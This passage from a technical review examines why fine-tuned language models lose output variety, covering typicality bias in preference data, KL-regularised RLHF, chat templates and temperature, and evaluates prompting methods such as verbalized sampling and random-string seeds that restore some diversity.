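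$$P(i \text{ rated more helpful than } j) = \sigma\big(\alpha(\bar{\ell}_i - \bar{\ell}_j)\big)$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is a response's average log-probability per token and σ is the logistic function. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, with a standard error of 0.07 in each case. In practical terms, a response that is one standard deviation less familiar than its rival has about a 41 percent chance of the higher helpfulness rating, and one that is a standard deviation more familiar has about a 59 percent chance. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

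They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and checked how often the preferred response was the one to which a base model assigned the higher probability. Across five base models, the rate was 4 to 12 percentage points above the 50 percent expected by chance. This is weaker evidence, because the pairs weren't matched for quality and good writing may be more probable than bad writing. GPT-4 supplied the judgments in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so those results don't describe human raters.

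The HelpSteer test is better, but equally correct responses can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may also assign higher probability to clear writing. Length could also raise α if raters prefer longer answers, because long responses may have higher average probabilities per token. Yang and colleagues found that models' predictions become more certain as a text goes on. The bias is probably real, but these estimates may be too high.

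### Whether the fitted number fits the formula

The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, but the HelpSteer estimate uses the average per token. Converting the estimate to the derivation's scale means dividing it by the number of tokens.

At β = 0.05, putting α = 0.57 directly into the formula gives γ = 12.4, which would raise answer A in the table from 30 to 90 percent. For 200-token responses, however, the converted α is 0.00285 and γ is 1.06, which would raise answer A to only 31 percent. Responses of different lengths would also have different exponents, so no single γ would describe the tuned model.

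The two measures agree when the answer is one token, such as a random number. In that case γ could be as high as 12.4, but only if a bias estimated from full responses also applies to single numbers. Both calculations assume that the reward model's scores are on the same scale as the ratings in the fit, but a developer may have changed the scale. HelpSteer therefore supports a positive α but provides little evidence of how much narrowing the bias causes.

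### Favourites that tuning did not inherit

Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. So if all the numbers from 0 to 100 are equally good answers, a model with typicality bias should still give the base model's most common answer, only more often. This fits West and Potts's result for Llama 3.1, whose base and tuned versions both gave 7 most often, and the metaphors in which time remained a river after tuning.

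This explanation doesn't fit text-davinci-002, which favoured 97, whereas davinci favoured 42. It also doesn't fit most of Ansari's models, since only three of the 15 kept their base model's favourite.

A defender of the theory could answer that RLHF usually starts from an SFT model, which may already have new favourites. If the KL penalty refers to the SFT model and raters' sense of the familiar matches the base model, the solution for equally good answers becomes

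$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y|x)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

The typicality bias theory can't easily explain severe narrowing onto a new favourite that SFT introduced. The bias narrows the model a great deal only if α/β is large, and then it also pulls the model back towards the base model's favourites. The new favourite can survive if α/β is small, but then the bias does little to narrow the model.

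In 2022, Paul Christiano suggested a different kind of sharpening, in which fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to give the answer it already assigns the highest probability, because that answer is usually the most reasonable. This general tendency would carry over to unfamiliar prompts, which could explain why janus saw narrowing in a greentext. But it would also preserve the base model's ranking of answers, so it has the same difficulty explaining 97.

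### Narrowing before any preference data

SFT caused nearly all of the loss of variety in Olmo 3's Think line. Because SFT uses no comparisons between responses, typicality bias in preference data can't have caused the loss at that stage. The bias could have contributed to the larger losses of variety during DPO in Olmo 3 Instruct and Tülu 3, since DPO has the same exact solution as RLHF.

A similar bias could still affect SFT through the choice of examples. FeedME, the method behind text-davinci-002, kept only samples that people gave the top rating. If the chance of a top rating were proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha}$, one round of this filter would raise the probabilities to the power 1 + α. The filter has no β to magnify the bias, so answer A would rise only from 30 to 36 percent, even with α = 0.57 for whole answers.

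*Verbalized Sampling*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, states in its abstract that typicality bias "plays a central role in mode collapse". Its evidence doesn't establish a role that large. The paper also presents the bias as an addition to other causes, including the SFT loss function, and the evidence fits that more modest claim much better. To measure the bias's share, someone could train one model on the original ratings and another on ratings adjusted for familiarity, then compare the variety of their outputs.

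### No reward for variety

Even if raters had no preference for familiar text, their ratings would give a model little reason to vary its answers. Christiano pointed out that the reward model scores one response to one prompt, so the score can't depend on what the language model would write on other occasions. People's real preferences do depend on this, since they enjoy a joke less if they heard it yesterday.

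Suppose a reward model scores two jokes 1.00 and 0.99. A model that always tells the first has an average reward of 1.00, and one that picks either joke with equal probability has 0.995, so pure reward maximisation favours always telling the first. But if a user asks twice and gets no value from a repeat, the expected total value, which standard RLHF does not measure, is 1.00 with the first model and about 1.49 with the second.

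Gwern makes the same argument about jokes. Training does not discourage a model from telling the same knock-knock joke every time if that joke scores even slightly higher than the alternatives. But if raters judge whole conversations, training can teach the model not to repeat a joke within a conversation. Consistent with this, West and Potts's tuned models typically avoided repeats when they listed ten random numbers in one reply, but heavily favoured certain numbers when each came from a separate request.

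Christiano thought RLHF might eventually learn to randomise but would need orders of magnitude more ratings. He also doubted that randomness is usually what people want. If a model gives a claim an 80 percent chance of being true, he would rather it always answered "Probably" than answered "Yes" 80 percent of the time and "No" the rest of the time. He saw a better case for randomness when someone samples a model several times and combines the results.

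This explanation accounts for why the training does nothing to stop a model repeating itself. It doesn't predict which answer the model will come to favor, and it needs some difference in reward for the narrowing to start. With a KL penalty, answers with equal rewards keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the reference model.

### Small preferences that grow

A very small difference in reward can greatly favor one response. At β = 0.05, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by e⁴, or about 55. In the usual model of preferences, that gap means that about 55 percent of raters prefer that response.

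Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider an even closer split, in which 51 percent of people prefer one response. If the reward model captures this split perfectly, a model trained only to maximise reward will always give the preferred response. A KL penalty reduces this effect by an amount that depends on β. The table shows how often the exact solution gives the preferred response if the reference model gives both equally often.

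| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% |

Unlike typicality bias, this mechanism can create new favourites, because the reward model may happen to score an unlikely answer a little higher than the others. Qwen3 1.7B's favourite number changed from 17 to 15. The odds of 15 over 17 were at most even before tuning and about 2,500 to 1 after it. If the odds had started even and β were 0.05, a reward gap of 0.4 would be enough to cause this change. Nobody has shown that such a gap existed, and Qwen's tuning may have worked differently. Text-davinci-002 was tuned without a reward model or KL penalty, so its preference for 97 needs another explanation, such as a small number of training examples.

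The calculation also describes a fully optimised model. Training normally stops earlier, so the result depends on the number of steps as well as β. Kirk and colleagues found that heavier penalties gave less varied summaries, the opposite of what the table implies, so something in practical training must outweigh the calculated effect in at least some cases.

### Whether the KL penalty protects variety

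Tomek Korbak, Ethan Perez and Chris Buckley gave the penalty a more favourable interpretation in 2022. They argued that reward maximisation is the wrong goal for a language model because it treats the model as a decision-maker that should find the best action, although a language model is also supposed to represent many possible texts. Without a penalty, the best solution is to put all the probability on the highest-scoring text, or to share it among texts that tie.

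In practice the result can be even narrower. In one of their examples, a model received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. Countless texts would earn the full reward, and repeating the word would not increase it, yet the tuned model repeated "Paris" as often as it could.

They show that, with the penalty, RLHF has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a starting belief using evidence. The reference model is the starting belief, and $e^{r/\beta}$ serves as the evidence. A text loses probability only to the extent that others score higher. The penalty therefore allows RLHF to keep the reference model's variety.

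Christiano disagreed with the premise, arguing that if variety matters, the reward should include it, and that staying close to web text is only a shortcut. To get ten varied attempts at a problem, for instance, one could lower the reward for each attempt the more it resembled the earlier ones. Korbak replied that nobody has a perfect reward model, so it makes sense to rely partly on what a language model has already learned from human writing.

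*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to reward maximisation, but treats the KL penalty as something that counteracts the loss and that developers must tune carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare successes count for more. An outcome with twice the reward of another should then come up twice as often, instead of replacing it entirely. Each update must treat the divisor as a constant, because otherwise the probabilities would cancel out of the average.

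*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*, by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, as an ICLR 2026 paper. The mode collapse in the latter's title is compatible with Korbak's view. In the exact solution, every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability, as Korbak's interpretation requires. But the output still loses variety if β is small compared with the differences in reward, because nearly all of the probability then goes to one response.

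### What the reference model passes on

Xiao and colleagues point out that RLHF can misrepresent people's preferences even when β is 1 and the reward model is perfect. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer coffee to tea, but the reference model suggests tea 80 percent of the time. The exact solution multiplies the two sets of proportions and rescales the results to sum to 100 percent, so the tuned model suggests coffee 27 percent of the time. If the reference model never suggests coffee, the tuned model never does either, however many people prefer it. They call this extreme case preference collapse.

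This is a good explanation of how narrowness can pass from one stage of training to the next. If SFT has already removed most of the alternatives, the KL penalty doesn't push the model to restore them. The explanation fits Olmo 3 Think, where variety stayed low after SFT, but it doesn't explain what narrowed the SFT model's outputs.

The experimental evidence for preference collapse is less convincing. Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt and found that Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B usually assigned one a far higher probability than the other. They suspect this is due to length, since every extra token lowers a response's probability. If tokens have an average log-probability of −1, a response that is ten tokens longer is about 22,000 times less likely. This pattern isn't evidence of low variety, because a model that never wrote the same answer twice could also show it.

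Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for less likely responses. The exact solution is then proportional to $e^r$, which reproduces the raters' proportions. The simple version failed badly on OPT-1.3B. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, exceeded 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Nonsensical texts far outnumber sensible ones, and the reward model may not score nonsense reliably.

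A second version therefore applied the bonus only to responses with high enough probability under the reference model and kept the KL penalty for the rest. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, where 0 is a perfect match. The measure compares preferences between pairs of responses, so it doesn't show whether the models' answers became more varied. But the failure of the simple version shows that a model can depend heavily on its reference model to stay coherent.

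### One writer instead of many

None of these arguments explains why text-davinci-002 gave fairly even random numbers in an imitation Python session. Gwern's explanation is that a base model has to infer from the prompt what sort of person is writing, and it can infer a different one for each completion. Tuning on ratings removes this uncertainty, because every good answer comes from the same imaginary writer, an assistant who pleases the average rater. The model can still represent chance events, such as a program's random output, because the ratings probably didn't involve them.

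The theory fits janus's observation that the narrowing was worst in questions and instructions. It also fits the base models whose outputs became very narrow when the text began "Sure! Happy to help", which suggests that an assistant's voice can produce stock answers even before tuning. It explains less well why text-davinci-002 strongly favoured the highest number when asked about a fair die, since the speaker only had to report a chance event.

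Gwern proposed a way to test the theory and perhaps fix the narrowing. A developer could label each training example with its rater's number. If 100 raters had each given a different random number, a request for an answer from "Rater #101" should produce a new random number, because the model would have learned that raters differ but would have no answer from that rater to copy. If the narrowing persisted with such labels, that would be evidence against the theory.

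### Chat templates as a trigger

Modern chat models use a chat template, which surrounds the user's request with special markers that show who is speaking. These markers explicitly signal that the model should write as an assistant. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) gave five tuned models the same requests with and without the template to test whether the template itself reduces variety.

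They generated ten responses to each of 512 prompts on six tasks, including questions and story completion, and 1,024 responses on each of three more open tasks. Variety was higher without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The difference was especially large when models continued short everyday stories from a collection called ROCStories:

| Model | Semantic diversity with template | Without template |
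|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.26 | 0.37 |

When the researchers also asked for random news, the headlines were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but without it they covered other subjects too, such as sport, health and politics.

The dialogue format mattered more than the exact markers. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones restored little variety, and plain user and assistant labels still gave less variety than the request alone. This supports the idea that the model responds to signs of a familiar kind of document.

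Some of the extra variety may have come from responses that did the task badly. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template and then tested it without one. Its score fell from 39 to 24 percent on grade-school arithmetic and from 31 to 16 percent on following checkable instructions. Without a template, a tuned model may sometimes continue the request as if it were a document instead of answering it.

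They trained the same base model on the same instructions without any template to separate the two effects. This version was more varied than the template version on eight of the nine tasks, scored 44 percent on arithmetic and did better on a test of response quality. So a model can learn to follow instructions and lose less variety than it does with a template. The comparison covers only one small model after SFT and leaves out the base model's variety, so it can't show how much narrowing remained.

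Chat templates help explain why the same model can give less varied outputs in a chat than elsewhere. They can't explain the original reports, because janus prompted text-davinci-002 with plain text, and the greentext about LaMDA's lawyer didn't look like a conversation with an assistant.

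## Getting variety back by temperature and by prompting

Leaving out the chat template brings back some variety, but it made one tuned Llama model much worse at arithmetic. Users can also raise the temperature or reword the request, and neither requires retraining. Rewording can be used with more models, because some reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, don't let users set the temperature.

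### Why a higher temperature adds so little

janus tried only two higher temperatures, on one question. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, tested many settings and scored the outputs on precision and recall. Precision is the share of outputs that are acceptable, and recall is how much of the range of acceptable texts they cover. For programming-contest problems, the researchers used pass@1 as precision and the gain from pass@1 to pass@100 as recall.

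In tuned Llama 3.1 models sampled at temperatures from 0.2 to 2, recall improved little or not at all as the temperature rose, and then fell. A small Olmo model fine-tuned on stories behaved similarly.

Verine and colleagues attribute this to the small number of tokens that make sense at most points in a text. They illustrate this with a model trained to write two numbers followed by the remainder when their product is divided by 97. The numbers should vary, but each pair has only one correct remainder. Raising the temperature at first made the model use more of the numbers that were rare in its training data. As the temperature rose further, the model began to get the remainders wrong, and recall eventually fell to zero.

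Ordinary text also mixes open choices with forced ones. Suppose a text has one open choice, where the model picks a good but rare option 10 percent of the time. It also has 20 forced tokens, each correct 99 percent of the time, with the remaining 1 percent spread evenly over 1,000 wrong tokens. The model produces the rare option and no errors in 8.2 percent of texts at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 1.2, it picks the rare option 13.8 percent of the time but gets all the forced tokens right in only 26 percent of texts. The share of texts with the rare option and no errors drops to 3.7 percent.

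These experiments changed the temperature of individual models and did not compare tuned models with their base models. Karouzos and colleagues cite them as showing that temperature cannot recover variety lost in training, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. West and Potts's test of random numbers supports that claim more directly, but only for numbers.

A moderate increase in temperature can still add variety when the usual setting is below 1. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) sent each open-ended request in a set to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 eight times. Raising the temperature from the recommended 0.6 to 1.0 increased the average number of distinct answers from 4.7 to 5.6.

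Verine and colleagues propose training models for recall instead. One of their loss functions raised the small Olmo model's recall on stories from 8.9 to 12.6 percent and left precision at 81 percent. In a Llama model tuned on Alpaca, recall rose from 4.4 to 26.9 percent, but precision fell from 83 to 57 percent.

### What verbalized sampling asks for

Verbalized sampling is a prompt that asks a model for several responses and a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues proposed it to counter the loss of variety they attribute to typicality bias. Their ready-made prompt tells the model to write five responses, give each a numeric probability, and sample them at random from the full distribution. Another version asks for responses from the "tails of the distribution", each with a probability below 0.10. The user adds an ordinary request, such as a short story about a bear.

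The researchers compared methods that all produce the same number of responses. Thirty jokes, for example, could come from any of these:

| Method | Request | How it produces 30 jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One joke | 30 separate calls |
| List | Five jokes | 6 separate calls |
| Multi-turn | One joke, then "another joke" | 30 turns in one conversation |
| Verbalized sampling | Five jokes with their probabilities | 6 separate calls |

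Verbalized sampling also has two longer versions. One has the model reason before it writes the list, and the other has it write more batches in later turns.

The theory behind the method assumes a model so collapsed that it always gives its most likely reply to a prompt. Such a model always gives the same joke when asked for one, and the same list of five when asked for five. If the list includes a probability for each joke, a program can use those probabilities to draw one at random. Zhang and colleagues prove that these draws could match the base model's distribution exactly, provided the list includes every possible response with the right probability. The proof doesn't show that a tuned model will produce such a list, and a list of five can't represent more than five jokes.

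### Results in creative writing

Zhang and colleagues tested models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on writing poems, stories and jokes. Each task had 100 prompts, with 30 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.7. Semantic diversity is scored from 0 to 100, and the table averages the scores reported for individual models, nine for poems and stories and ten for jokes.

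| Task | Direct | List | Verbalized sampling | Verbalized sampling relative to direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 1.9 times |
| Stories | 22.3 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 1.6 times |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 2.1 times |

In some of the printed examples, verbalized sampling changes the plot as well as the wording. Three stories beginning "Without a goodbye", all from direct prompting, are about a woman called Elara who has vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story has a friend announcing by email that he is moving to Patagonia, another has the last star going out, and a third has a DJ collapsing behind his turntables. When asked directly for a joke about drinking, one model gave five versions of a joke about atoms, which were already among ChatGPT's four most common joke subjects in early 2023.

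Average quality, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell slightly, from 62 to 61 for poems, from 60 to 57 for stories and from 84 to 83 for jokes. The version that reasons first did better on poems, with a diversity of 25.8 and a quality of 65.

The paper reports that larger models gain more from the method, but the poem scores only partly support this. The basic prompt added 6.4 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 4.6 for the larger GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, gained much more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

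People also judged the outputs more varied. Raters scored pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), with one model and 30 pairs per method for each task:

| Task | Direct | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The paper's main reported gain in human evaluation, 25.7 percent, matches only its result for poems. The gain was about 12 percent for stories and 64 percent for jokes. Raters judged variety, so these gains don't show that people liked the texts more.

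Another headline figure, that verbalized sampling "recovers 66.8%" of the base model's diversity, comes from poems by a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The base model's diversity score was 45.4. After DPO, the tuned model scored 10.8 with direct prompts and about 30 with verbalized sampling, or about two thirds of the base score. Verbalized sampling recovered only about 56 percent of the lost diversity, because the tuned model already kept 24 percent of the base score with direct prompts. Some of the base model's diversity may also have come from bad poems.

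Verbalized sampling had little effect on factual accuracy or on refusals of harmful requests. On 300 factual questions, the model's top answer was right 33 percent of the time with the method and 31 percent with direct prompts. Six models refused 97.5 percent of a set of harmful requests with the method and 98.2 percent without it.

### How much the list does by itself

Simply asking for five responses produced most of the measured gain in variety. By the averages above, it accounted for about 66 percent of the improvement over direct prompting for poems, 59 percent for stories and 85 percent for jokes. Asking for probabilities as well produced the rest.

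Asking for a list made an even bigger difference for questions with many short correct answers, such as "Name a US state". Zhang and colleagues collected 100 responses to each of 40 questions, with the list and verbalized sampling prompts asking for 20 at a time. Direct prompts covered 10 percent of the correct answers, lists 64 percent and verbalized sampling 67 percent.

In human ratings, the list alone accounted for less of the gain in longer texts: nearly all of it for jokes, about a third for poems and hardly any for stories. These comparisons are small, but they suggest that asking for probabilities may help more when a response involves many choices. GPT-4.1's poems are consistent with this, with an embedding diversity of 10.6 for both direct prompts and lists, and 15.2 for verbalized sampling.

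The prompts also differed in more than the request for probabilities. For creative writing, the list prompt asked for a plain list of texts, while the verbalized prompt asked for structured records and mentioned "the full distribution". Either change could have affected the responses. A cleaner test would keep the structured format and that phrase but replace the probability with an irrelevant number.

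*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent comparison, was less favourable to verbalized sampling. It used a prompt that simply asks for all the answers to a question. On a set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers per question, this prompt gave 92.8 percent coverage for GPT-4o and 92.4 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A version with stated probabilities gave 87.2 and 93.8 percent, and the original verbalized sampling prompt gave 77.6 and 89.3 percent. The researchers left verbalized sampling out of their main experiments because it did about as well as their own prompt, or worse.

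That result is good evidence that asking for probabilities adds little when the task is to list short answers. It is weaker evidence about poems and stories, where human raters saw a clearer advantage for verbalized sampling over a list than for jokes.

### What the stated probabilities mean

The numbers can't be literal probabilities of long texts. Even if every token in a 200-token poem had a probability of 90 percent, the model would write that exact poem about seven times in ten billion tries. Almost any poem therefore has a probability below 0.10, so the instruction should have no effect if taken literally. In the experiments with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, lower limits generally made creative writing more varied. The models probably treated a low limit as a request for something less conventional.

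The exact definition of the number also made little difference. Zhang and colleagues tried seven, including a percentage, a confidence score and perplexity, and none was consistently best.

For short factual answers, GPT-4.1's coverage was highest with a limit of about 0.1 and dropped slightly at 0.01. The researchers excluded lower limits because the models often returned nothing.

For short answers, the stated probabilities can resemble real frequencies. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to list the US states with a probability for each, then compared these with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a large collection of web text. The KL divergence was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Claude, compared with 0.44 for a list giving every state equal probability.

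But this comparison is with web text, not with the model's own answers. When asked directly for one state 500 times, both models mostly named a few, such as California and Texas, which their stated probabilities didn't predict. In Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o could likewise state a 70–30 split but failed to follow it, so a program should make the random draw instead of the model.

### One varied list or many varied answers

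A list of five different jokes gives variety to someone who reads the whole list, but not to a thousand people who each read only the first joke, if the same joke always comes first. To give those people different jokes, a chat service would have to generate five jokes for each request and show one at random. If the model always wrote the same list, two people would still get the same joke one time in five.

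The main diversity score, the average distance between pairs of responses, can't show whether each call produces a new list. Six lists of five jokes give thirty responses, which form 435 pairs. If all six lists contained the same five unrelated jokes, only 75 pairs would be identical, so the average distance would still be 83 percent of that for thirty unrelated jokes.

The random-number test has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues asked models to simulate a fair six-sided die and collected 600 rolls per method, in lists of five where the method used lists. The average KL divergence from an even distribution was 0.93 for direct prompts, 0.06 for lists and 0.03 for verbalized sampling. A model that always wrote "1, 2, 3, 4, 5" would score 0.18, far better than direct prompting, without any randomness. Tuned models tend to avoid repeats within a list, which can lower the score in the same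 way.

Better evidence about separate answers comes from simulated conversations. Models played people who had earned two dollars for a task and were deciding how much to donate to a charity. At each turn, the model wrote several replies, and a program chose one to continue the conversation. Zhang and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the simulated donations with those of real participants. Lower values mean a closer match.

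| Method | Average over nine models |
|---|---|
| Direct | 0.39 |
| List | 0.29 |
| Five replies, drawn by stated probability | 0.25 |
| Number of replies left to the model, drawn evenly | 0.20 |

Asking for several replies therefore increased realistic variety, even though only one reply was used each time. The best version ignored the stated probabilities and drew evenly among the replies. This doesn't prove that even draws are better, because the two verbalized versions also differed in the number of replies. The simulations matched individual participants only slightly better, with the average error per conversation falling from 0.65 to 0.63.

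### Random strings as a source of variety

Misaki and Akiba designed a prompt for cases where each answer comes from a separate call. It tells the model to write a random string of characters and then use the string to choose its answer. The choice can then depend on many small random draws instead of a single draw in which one token is much more likely than the others.

To choose among a few options, the models often added up the characters' numeric codes, divided by the number of options and used the remainder. The string "k7Q" has the codes 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, which could stand for tails. For a 70–30 choice between A and B, the model could divide by 10 and choose A for any remainder from 0 to 6. Here the remainder is 3, so it would choose A.

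The characters don't have to be very random. If each character independently has an even code 90 percent of the time, the sum of ten codes is even about 55 percent of the time, and the sum of thirty is even very close to 50 percent of the time. The method fails if the model keeps writing the same string or uses only a predictable first character.

Misaki and Akiba asked GPT-4o for heads 30 percent of the time and tails 70 percent. They scored its answers by Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. Without a string, GPT-4o scored 0.117, the same as a model that always answers tails. With a string, its score fell to 0.010. A random-number generator scored 0.002 with the same number of draws, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well once it used a string.

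The method also helped with open-ended requests. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1 on the test with eight calls per request:

| Method | Distinct answers out of 8 | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for a diverse answer, temperature 0.6 | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Same, temperature 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Paraphrased requests | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| Random string | 6.19 | 5.92 |

The random string gave the most distinct answers, but a temperature of 1.0 scored slightly higher on utility. For creative tasks, the model often built a template and used the string to fill in its parts. This can vary a story's details without changing its shape, so more distinct answers don't necessarily mean more varied plots.

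Misaki and Akiba warn that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the calculations wrong. Putting a random string in the prompt also worked, although DeepSeek-R1 handled unequal probabilities better with strings it had written itself.

### Whether prompting can undo a change in the weights

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without further training. Their experiment changed only whether Olmo 3 Think wrote out its reasoning. They did not ask for several answers at once, so their result doesn't rule out restoring variety with other prompts, even though their conclusion appears to contradict the prompting results.

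Training can narrow a model's answers to a direct request while leaving it able to produce alternatives when prompted differently. janus's imitation Python session was an early example.

No prompt tested so far has brought back all the variety. Even with verbalized sampling, the diversity score of the tuned Tülu model's poems stayed about a third below the base model's. A better prompt also doesn't change what the model does for people who ask in the ordinary way.
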